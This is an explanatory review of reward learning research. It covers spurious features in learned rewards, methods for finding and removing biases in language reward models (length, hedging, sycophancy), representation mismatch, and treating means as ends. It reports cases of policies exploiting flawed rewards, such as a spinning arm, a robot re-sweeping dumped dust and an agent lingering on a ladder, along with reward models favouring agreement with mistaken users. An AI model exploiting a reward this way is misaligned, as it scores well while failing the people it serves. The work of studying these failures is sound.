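Counts of demonstrations and comparisons leave out the work people do to set up the learning. Someone has to think of hand-written features, program them, and correct them when the behaviour looks wrong. In Abbeel and Ng's method, someone may also have to inspect the resulting policies. They show that inspecting k + 1 policies is always enough, where k is the number of features, but with 64 features that is still up to 65 policies.

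End-to-end learning also takes design work, which published comparisons seldom count. The fullest scene description that Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues considered had 97 numbers: the joint angles, the positions of joints and objects, and the rotation of every joint. The angles and object positions are enough in principle to calculate the rest, but networks learned features better when the researchers did that calculation for them. With all 97 numbers, however, the networks often learned accidental patterns, so the researchers cut the list to 36 by hand. Even then, they had to train each feature on only positions or only rotations.

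The researchers also planned the baseline's demonstrations carefully. For the reward with three features, they recorded 60 demonstrations, some about each feature, some about each pair and some about all three. They could plan these only because they already knew the features. Someone who chooses a network to avoid naming features would have to collect demonstrations without that knowledge, and would probably need more of them.

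Whether writing a feature by hand saves time depends on how often the feature gets reused. If collecting 200 rankings takes a day, a designer who spends a day writing a formula for closeness to the laptop saves time only if the formula replaces more than 200 rankings. That may never happen with one user and one task, but a hundred users can share the formula, and each has to provide only enough data for a personal set of weights.

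## Finding out which features a learned reward uses

A learned reward rarely has a part as easy to check as a weight on closeness to a laptop, and accurate predictions on new comparisons are a poor substitute for that check. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes reward networks that predicted preferences very well but still led to terrible behaviour.

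### How a network picks up a spurious feature

Tien and colleagues used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, so that a program could label the comparisons. They trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
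|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the successful policy (45.0 against 3.4 in the first task), so reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

In that task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive effect. Joint speed is a spurious feature here, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what people care about. A small effect does little harm while the feature stays in its usual range, but the policy pushed joint speed far outside that range.

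The feeding error involved a relevant input. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the network could use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. This gives a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one at the mouth. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors reward confusion and compares them with a failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching it.

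Tien and colleagues found several things that made the problem worse:

- Irrelevant inputs. In the first task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds.
- Noise in the preferences. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
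- Missing inputs. When the reward network could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time.

Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Reward learning failed on the itch task even with more data, perfect labels and no irrelevant inputs. The task's true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network's inputs contained enough information to compute this, but it never learned the rule. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched sharply improved performance.

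These results are mainly a reason for caution about comparisons collected in advance, since people who kept comparing clips during training would have seen the spinning arm and rated it lower.

To diagnose the errors, Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, which measures how the reward responds to a small change in that input. They could interpret the result because every input was a named quantity, such as the speed of a particular joint. A language reward model has no such inputs, so researchers have to supply the names.

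### Changing one thing at a time

A reward may be higher on average for polite answers than for impolite ones without depending on politeness, because polite answers may also be longer or better spelled. To test whether a reward depends on an attribute such as politeness, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite each answer so that only that attribute changes.

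Rewriting a text to change one attribute can also change others. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

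Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again, has no typos, and also has a reward of −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. The method is guaranteed to work if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first condition seems doubtful for length, since lengthening a text usually adds content and shortening it removes content.

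For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on similar rewrites to teach it which attributes should change the reward.

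Regression can handle many attributes at once. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label dialogues for 19 named features, then fitted a linear reward, a weighted sum of those features, to the scores of a reward model that has no named features of its own. After the reward model was trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The regression controls only for the listed features, so an unlisted one can still distort the weights.

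The trained model also disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. Some of these labels may be questionable, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the model got wrong both before and after this training.

### Finding a direction and removing it

The methods so far use only the reward's output. A linear probe, a simple linear model trained to read a named concept from an embedding, looks at the numbers from which the reward is computed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, build probes from pairs of answers. They average the final embeddings of the answers with the concept, subtract the average for those without it, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p. They then remove this direction from every embedding h:

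h_new = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is usually 1. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, and the reward weights are (2, 1). A concise answer has the embedding (1, 1) and a verbose version of it has (4, 5), so their rewards are 3 and 13. The difference is (3, 4), which gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Removing p turns both embeddings into (0.16, −0.12), with a reward of 0.2, and the advantage of the verbose answer is gone.

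With a linear reward layer, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − α(w · p)p. The model needs no retraining, but the reward also loses anything useful that varies along p.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the developer Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant, built on the language model DeBERTa. For each school mathematics question in the length test, they wrote a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a verbose correct one of about 480 words. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

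| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones and appeared competent only because it preferred longer answers. The four newer models were trained on data curated to eliminate this preference, and they came to penalize length, sometimes enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one. Removing the length direction improved all four, though the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

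The verbose answers were single rewrites, so other changes, such as new mistakes, may explain part of the penalty. The penalty was also hard to detect in ordinary use. When the models chose among 64 sampled answers to new mathematics questions, length and reward were almost uncorrelated for the four newer models even before the removal. After the removal, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

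Two more biases yielded, at least in part:

- Uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the removal, the penalty was below two points for every model. The models also began to respond to hedging more sensibly. On a broad knowledge test, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored direct answers above hedged ones about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify the right answer. Afterwards it did so 65% of the time when it could and 34% when it could not.
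- Position. All five models were more accurate when the correct option stood in certain places in a list. For DeBERTa on mathematics questions, the standard deviation across the four places fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it did not improve (7.6 before, 7.7 after).

Overall accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with the probes combined. But removing too much can still make a model worse. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's preferred statement of confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") and the correctness of its answers. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, where those directions evidently carried useful information.

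### Biases that resist removal

The method did not work well on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever the user suggests. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with mistaken users in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On the knowledge test, the AllenAI model sided with a mistaken user 36% of the time, down from 50%. On questions it had got wrong by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion 37% of the time, down from 83%. In most of the models, a classifier trained on the embeddings could barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement, so removing a single direction could not eliminate one and keep the other.

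The last bias concerned style. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model gave higher scores to text typical of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Reber and colleagues' objection to naive comparisons applies here too, because good answers may simply be more probable under Qwen2.5-7B.

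Fein and colleagues classify style as too complex for linear removal, but their test supports this classification less clearly for style than for sycophancy. After they removed one direction, a classifier's score for recognizing style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. For length, which they call simple, the score fell to between 0.51 and 0.77.

Even when a penalty reduces one bias, training may strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. The Skywork reward favored both long answers and confident ones, so when length no longer increased the total reward, training favored confidence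 more strongly.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can give identical results whether a correction removed a bias, shifted the reward to another bias or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The damage appears when the system trained on the corrected reward writes answers outside that set. The accurate reward networks of Tien and colleagues failed for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it. They recommend training at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

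### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Rewrites and probes can reveal only the features that somebody thought to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched without choosing features in advance. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as the answer.

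Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked answers were mostly fragments of computer code but also included "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that words for minorities appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

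They also compared the models with people's rankings of some 7,500 things and concepts on a public website. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th. The users are not a representative sample, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which may come from the pretrained models.

The search is exhaustive only for one-token answers to an odd question. A word that scores badly alone may not lower the score of a sentence that contains it, and even testing every pair of tokens would mean computing billions of scores. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward. Many of its highest-scoring results were ungrammatical and full of emojis.

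### Attribution along the weight vector

A reward model's last step, w · h_last + b, is simple enough that the reward can be split exactly into contributions from different parts of the model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a software library for doing this. The embedding h_last is the sum of the token's initial embedding and two contributions from each layer, one from the part that gathers information from other tokens and one from the part that processes it further. Multiplying each term by w splits the reward into 65 pieces for a model with 32 layers.

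By this measure, the final layers produce most of the reward. In both models that Nadaf examined, the second part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality tested.

Nadaf then tested whether the components that contribute most directly to the reward also affect it most when replaced. In a pair of answers, he replaced one component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measured the change in reward. The rankings by direct contribution and by effect of replacement did not agree, with an average correlation of −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores. In one Skywork example, the last layer had the largest direct contribution, but replacing part of the first layer had the largest effect. Early layers add little to the reward directly, but all later layers depend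 on their output. The test shows that attribution can mislead, but it covered only three pairs per model, too few to estimate how often this happens.

Nadaf also compared w with directions for six concepts. In the Skywork model, all six pointed partly the same way as w, including confidence (a cosine of 0.26) and hedging (0.25), even though these concepts are opposites. Both directions probably also contain something else that the example pairs had in common, such as general quality, so a positive cosine with w may not mean that the model rewards the labelled concept.

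### Do legibility and expressiveness trade off?

The evidence doesn't support a general trade-off between making a reward easy to read and letting it express complicated preferences. A language reward model is unreadable even though its last layer is linear, but a network can also compute a named feature, as when Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues taught a robot one feature at a time. In the itch-scratching task, adding a named feature made the reward easier to read and the behaviour much better.

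A suitable feature can also make a complicated reward simple to describe. The Binaryworld reward cannot be written as a weighted sum of the nine cell colours, but it becomes a one-line rule once the number of blue cells is a feature.

Designers face a trade-off when nobody can name all the relevant features. An embedding may capture things people care about but have never listed, along with spurious features nobody has noticed. A designer who keeps only the named features loses both, and one who keeps the whole embedding can't say what the unnamed part of the reward depends on.

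Feature names are also of limited use when the right judgment depends on context. For example, a good reward should favour agreement with the user only when the user is right. A designer can easily write down "the user is right" as a feature, but computing it is as hard as judging the answer.

When a network computes a named feature, researchers need to check that its output matches the name. Anyone can verify a formula for the tilt of a cup by reading it, but a network that outputs "tilt" has to be tested on many positions of the hand, including those that only an optimized policy would reach.

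## Is representation mismatch the root problem of reward learning?

Many of the failures described so far involve representation mismatch, a gap between the features people use to judge behavior and those the machine uses to compute its reward. A robot without a feature for distance to the laptop carries the cup over it, and a network that rewards joint speed makes an arm spin. Bobu, Peng and colleagues treat closing this gap as the "foundational problem" of robot learning.

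### The argument from two representations

Written out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs as follows:

1. People do not judge a situation in full detail. They judge it through a representation of their own, which keeps what matters for the task and drops the rest.
2. The machine interprets their demonstrations and comparisons through another representation, as if people had judged by that one.
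3. If the machine's representation lacks something people judged by, or contains it only in a form that is hard to extract, the machine can infer the wrong reward, however good its inference is.
4. None of the usual ways of building a representation makes the two match.
5. Many failures of robot learning therefore come from mismatch, and researchers should align the representation itself as well as teaching the task.

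The first premise is based on findings from psychology and neuroscience that people often ignore attributes irrelevant to their task. The third premise has the strongest support, because the five-cell world of Haug and colleagues is a clear example of it. The conclusion refers to "many failures", which is a weaker claim than calling mismatch the root of the whole problem.

One example from Bobu, Peng and colleagues is a textbook robot that earns reward for each bit of dust it sweeps up. It earns the most reward by dumping the dust on the floor and sweeping it up again. They blame the robot's representation, which includes the amount of dust collected but not whether the robot adds dust to the floor or covers the whole house.

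They set four requirements for a good representation. It should capture everything the person's reward depends on, and nothing irrelevant. People should be able to teach it with little time and effort, and to understand it. The table shows how each type falls short. The graphs in the last row represent a scene as objects and relations, such as a mug "on top of" a table.

| Representation | Captures everything relevant | Leaves out the irrelevant | Easy to teach | Readable |
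|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors record it | No | No, needs very large and varied data | No |
| Separate features | Only what someone thought of | Mostly, if the list is short | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes |
| Embedding learned without human labels | May capture the wrong things | Small by design | Only if it captured the right things | Perhaps to its designer |
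| Embedding learned with human labels | More likely | Small by design | Yes, if it captured the right things, but labels take effort | Perhaps to its designer |
| Graph | Only what someone included | Relations multiply with the square of the number of objects | Yes, if complete and small | Yes |

The requirements conflict. Raw observations satisfy the first but do worse on the other three, and each feature added for completeness may be irrelevant to the next task. Bobu and Peng propose that people first teach the robot what matters, with input meant for that purpose, and only then teach it a particular task. They also distinguish features the robot lacks, which have to be taught from the beginning, from features it has learned badly, which only need more data.

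### When a person overlooks a shortcut

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a machine wrongly assumes that a person sees the world as it does. Their simulated mazes have a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. The blocks contain some lighter blue squares that a walker can pass through. One walker prefers the pink goal but thinks every block is solid. In two of the three mazes, this walker can't find a way to the pink goal and settles for the yellow one.

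Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the walker knows every route. From these three paths it concluded, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. Rane and colleagues instead inferred the reward R and the walker's picture of the maze T together:

P(R, T given the path) ∝ P(path given R and T) × P(R, T).

This model correctly inferred a preference for pink from the third maze, where the walker could reach the pink goal without a shortcut and did.

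A hundred people watched the same paths. For the walker who preferred pink and overlooked the shortcuts, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three scenarios. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and at 0.76 with the standard one. Each correlation is based on only four points, one per scenario, so the difference between them is weak evidence about how people reason, and it is much less clear than the standard model's confident mistake.

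Rane and colleagues also give a bound on the harm. The performance lost by ignoring the person's picture of the world is at most

γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between the real and imagined transition probabilities).

For a walker who mistakes an open square for a wall, that difference is 2, the maximum. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180 times the largest reward, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 times that reward. The bound therefore allows for a disaster in the paper's own example but doesn't show that one would happen.

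The study supports the mismatch argument only if "representation" includes beliefs about what is possible. The walker's reward depends on the colour of the goal, which the machine can see, and the walker was the one who lacked a concept. With the walker's representation, the machine could not have used the shortcuts, so the remedy was to model what the walker noticed. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) nevertheless make the general claim, in *Concept Alignment*, that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

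### Similar judgments, faster learning

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) provide broader evidence in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 on each of ten values, including morality, honesty and loyalty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to each other.

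The researchers then obtained similarity ratings for the same actions from 20 language models. Correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. A simple learning agent received one model's table of similarities as its only representation. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a noisy version of the human rating for the action it chose. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

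Similarity matters because the agent predicts a new action's rating from those of similar actions. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues analyse, the agent knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, which have similarity c to each other and g to a new one. If each action's similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is

g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c).

Suppose the known actions are 2 and 1 points worse than average, with c = 0.5. If people see the new action as quite similar to both (g = 0.6), the prediction is −1.2. A machine with g = 0.1 predicts −0.2 and treats the new action as nearly harmless.

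For five of the ten values, the table shows the correlation between a model's agreement with people and the average rating of the actions the agent chose.

| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

The effect on new actions was positive for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that a shared representation doesn't help there because people differ too much in what they find difficult. For morality, better agreement was associated with slightly more bad choices (actions rated below 50) during learning, though most of these were borderline.

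Language models differ in many ways, so the correlations alone don't prove that similarity judgments explain the differences in performance. Two further tests are more convincing. In the first, the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarities towards people's, and performance improved for every model. In the second, they built a table in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. Agents that used it to learn morality chose an immoral action in 594 of 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for agents with the human table. When the reward was the length of the description, the length table worked better than the human table during learning, so human similarity judgments are not the best representation for every reward.

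The human table may have had an advantage because it already contained some of the values the agent had to learn. All 50 actions came from a collection about justice, and people probably rated two unfair actions as similar partly because both were unfair. Wynn and colleagues call a human-like representation helpful but not sufficient.

### Mistaking means for ends

A learned reward can fail completely even when no feature is missing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for a learner that can assign any reward to each state and has unlimited comparisons. The learner fails because its model of how people choose is wrong.

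A person comparing two short clips usually considers where each is heading. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that people score a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of its final state. Value here means the total future reward, relative to the long-run average, that the best policy would collect from that state. The standard method assumes that people add up only the rewards within the clip.

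Suppose every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, one to state A and the other to state B. The starting state's reward cancels, so the person's choice depends on value(A) − value(B). The standard method instead models the choice as depending on r(A) − r(B). If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, the only reward that fits is the value function plus a constant. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but doesn't recover the true reward.

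To see the damage, take their three-state example with a reward of 20 for the end that the person wants.

| State | True reward | Value (relative to the starting state) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 |

Each attempt to leave the start has a 1% chance of success. From the means, the agent can stay or go on to the end, which leads back to the start. The best policy always moves on and earns 19 per cycle of about 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. But if the agent treats the values as rewards, staying at the means appears to earn 18.6 per step and moving on 0.38. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

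In this example, even a learned reward that is 93% true reward and only 7% value keeps the agent at the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the end is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach again. With longer clips, the standard method learns such a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

A task is vulnerable when the agent can only rarely reach the most rewarding states and can linger in a state that is promising but unrewarding. Both conditions hold in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward and it climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. The reward network also learned its own features from the screen, so the game illustrates the theorem but isn't a clean test of it. The sweeping robot fits this diagnosis as well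 as the earlier one, since collecting dust is a means to a clean floor.

People's feedback can depart from the standard model in other ways. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments from 2015 in which people rated how good an action was compared with the best one available. When a learner treated these ratings as immediate rewards, it could end up staying in unrewarding states. In principle, using an action's exact shortfall from the best one as the reward leads to the right policy, but in later experiments approximations of this shortfall often led to poor behaviour. A better account of what the feedback means would help with this problem in a way that extra features would not.

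### One choice, two rewards

Even with the right features and the right model of choice, several rewards may still fit the data. Marklund and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health.

Suppose Alice and her assistant both judge food by exactly two features, health and sweetness. Vegetables have the values (1, 0) and ice cream has (0, 1). If Alice's weights are 2 and 1, she likes both qualities but puts health first. If they are 0 and −1, she doesn't care about health and dislikes sweet food. In both cases, vegetables score one point more than ice cream, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same 73% chance that she picks the vegetables.

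A healthy ice cream, with values (1, 1), would beat vegetables by 3 to 2 under the first weights and lose by −1 to 0 under the second. The assistant can't learn whether to buy it by watching Alice choose between the original two foods, even a thousand times. It can find out by asking her about the healthy ice cream, without changing its representation.

### When people disagree

Each of these examples involves one person. Reward models for language systems usually pool comparisons from many people, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the pooled comparisons may not fit any reward.

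Let p be the average probability, over all the people, of choosing one answer over another. A representation may be unable to distinguish this pair of answers from some other pairs. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same. Finally, let s be the probability that the learned reward predicts, σ(difference in reward). The excess loss is the amount by which the reward's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one, which a model that knew every p would achieve. It splits exactly into two parts:

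excess loss = average D(p, q) + average D(q, s),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the extra penalty for predicting q when the true probability is p.

The first part is the embedding loss, which comes from distinctions that people make but the representation does not capture. The second is the agreement cost, which remains when no single reward can reproduce even the averaged choices. The split is exact because s is the same for all pairs with the same representation, so replacing p by its average over those pairs does not change the fit between choices and reward.

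Dong and colleagues illustrate the agreement cost with three answers, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Such a cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Suppose everyone judges by the same three features:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One third of the people give accuracy a weight of 3 and each other feature a weight of 1. They score answers A, B and C at 12, 10 and 8, so they rank them A, B, C. Another third favour brevity in the same way and rank them B, C, A. The rest favour warmth and rank them C, A, B. If everyone chooses the answer with the higher score, two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

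Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the choice. Odds of 2/3 to 1/3 are 2 to 1, so a reward would have to satisfy

- r(A) − r(B) = log 2
- r(B) − r(C) = log 2
- r(C) − r(A) = log 2

The left sides add up to 0, since each reward is added once and subtracted once. The right sides add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no reward satisfies all three equations, even with a perfect representation of every answer.

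If a representation gives A and C the same features, their comparisons with B are averaged together. B beats A one time in three and C two times in three, so its average win rate is one half. A reward that scores all three answers equally fits this average exactly, so the agreement cost is 0 and the embedding loss is D(2/3, 1/2), about 0.057 per comparison. If the representation instead gives each answer different features, the embedding loss is 0. The best available reward still scores the answers equally, so the agreement cost is now 0.057.

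### Is there a best size of representation?

Dong and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general. Adding dimensions to a representation without losing any distinctions never increases the embedding error, but it makes more cycles visible and raises a lower bound on the agreement cost. They conclude that a representation of intermediate size can be better than both the smallest and the largest, and that the best size depends on the data.

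They tested this on simulated people and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot answers. For the real data, they represented the items with pretrained sentence embeddings and varied the number of dimensions. In each case, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

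The experiments support the split more strongly than they support choosing a smaller representation. In the three-answer example the total stayed at 0.057. With perfect fitting on the full set of preferences, a richer representation can never raise the total, because a reward can keep the old scores without using the new distinctions. The theorem avoids this objection by considering only rewards whose differences stay within limits set by the averaged choices, and those limits can exclude the best-fitting reward.

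A higher total at large dimensions therefore probably reflects imperfect fitting. In the reward-model experiments, gradient descent had to fit a separate score for each group of indistinguishable items, and a richer representation creates more groups. In the experiments with direct preference optimization, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so nothing adapted to the new dimensions. Limited data is still a good reason to prefer fewer dimensions, but the presence of cycles alone is not.

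Training the representation and the reward together does not guarantee a good balance. Dong and colleagues model repeated rounds in which the system shifts towards answers with higher rewards. The embedding error and the frequency of cycles need not fall from one round to the next, and the process can settle only when all remaining answers have equal rewards. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss increased.

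### What the defenders can answer

Bobu, Peng and colleagues allow a robot to align with several people's representations separately, with their union, or with the union first and each individual later. The union alone doesn't help in the three-answer example, because everyone already uses the same features. Separate weights for the three groups, like those Barreto and colleagues learn for each rater, remove the loss of agreement entirely. The representation was adequate, and the mistake was fitting one reward for everybody. If the system can give only one answer, someone must still decide whose weights count.

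A stronger reply is that mismatch is the root problem because it must be fixed before anything else can be. If the representation has lost a feature, no model of human choice and no number of comparisons can recover it. Once the features are right, researchers can improve the model of human choice, ask better questions or learn separate rewards.

The right representation can also correct the model of how people choose. Bobu and Peng suggest that a robot should interpret a person's options as they appear in that person's representation. Suppose there are ten slightly different paths over the laptop and one around it, and the user sees only two options, "over" and "around". A user with no preference goes around half the time. The standard model counts eleven options because it separates paths the user doesn't distinguish, so it predicts that this user will go around only one time in eleven.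 To fit the observed 50%, it gives the path around the laptop an extra reward of log 10, or about 2.3.

Not every failure reduces to mismatch in this way. In the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the person and the machine distinguish exactly the same states. A definition of representation broad enough to include the person's plans for the future, or Alice's reasons for eating vegetables, would make every wrong reward a mismatch. The claim that mismatch is the root problem would then no longer help a designer decide what to repair.

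### Necessary, sufficient or most common

Representation matters most as a necessary condition for reward learning. The representation must contain, in a usable form, whatever the reward depends on in the situations the machine will reach. In the itch-scratching task of Tien and colleagues, the inputs contained all of this information, but not in a usable enough form. The representation can omit features that hardly affect behaviour, as in many of the grids of Haug and colleagues. It also doesn't have to match how people represent the world, since the robot may need to notice a shortcut or a useful tool that the person has overlooked.

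Matching representations are not enough to make reward learning succeed. Confusing means with ends, asking uninformative questions and pooling incompatible preferences all lead to errors even when every relevant feature is present. A correct reward and a sensible plan may still not produce the right behaviour. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) describes robots that generate a plan reflecting what people want and then make movements that contradict the plan.

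It is still unknown whether mismatch is the most common cause of failure. The review by Bobu, Peng and colleagues does not include a count of failures by cause, and some failures, like the sweeping robot's, have two reasonable diagnoses. Experiments that change one component at a time could show which diagnosis is right. Tien and colleagues came close to this when they varied the inputs and the noise in the preferences separately. A designer can run a similar check by adding the feature suspected to be missing and refitting the reward to the same comparisons. If the error remains, the designer can next examine the model of how people choose, the questions, and whether the people who answered them want the same thing.

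## Measuring how well a machine representation matches human concepts

Adding a suspected feature and refitting the reward tests one guess at a time, but a designer choosing between two embeddings needs a score for the whole representation. Researchers get this score either by trying to compute people's features from the embedding or by checking whether people's similarity judgments match the similarities between embedded items.

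### Recovering human features with a linear map

Bobu, Peng and colleagues score the match between a machine's representation φ_R and a person's representation φ_H as

match = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ × (how many numbers φ_R contains).

The sum runs over situations s. F is a table of weights that turns the machine's numbers into estimates of the person's feature values, and min_F means that we use the table with the smallest total squared error. Each column of F is a linear probe for one concept. The squared error is zero when every human feature is a weighted sum of the machine's numbers. The last term subtracts λ for each number in the representation, because unnecessary numbers can carry spurious features.

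Suppose the user in the cup example judges each situation by the cup's tilt and closeness to the laptop, both scaled from 0 to 1, and a network represents each situation by three numbers.

| Situation | Tilt | Closeness | Embedding | Estimated tilt | Estimated closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, away from the laptop | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upright, over the laptop | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
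| On its side, away from the laptop | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| On its side, over the laptop | 1 | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

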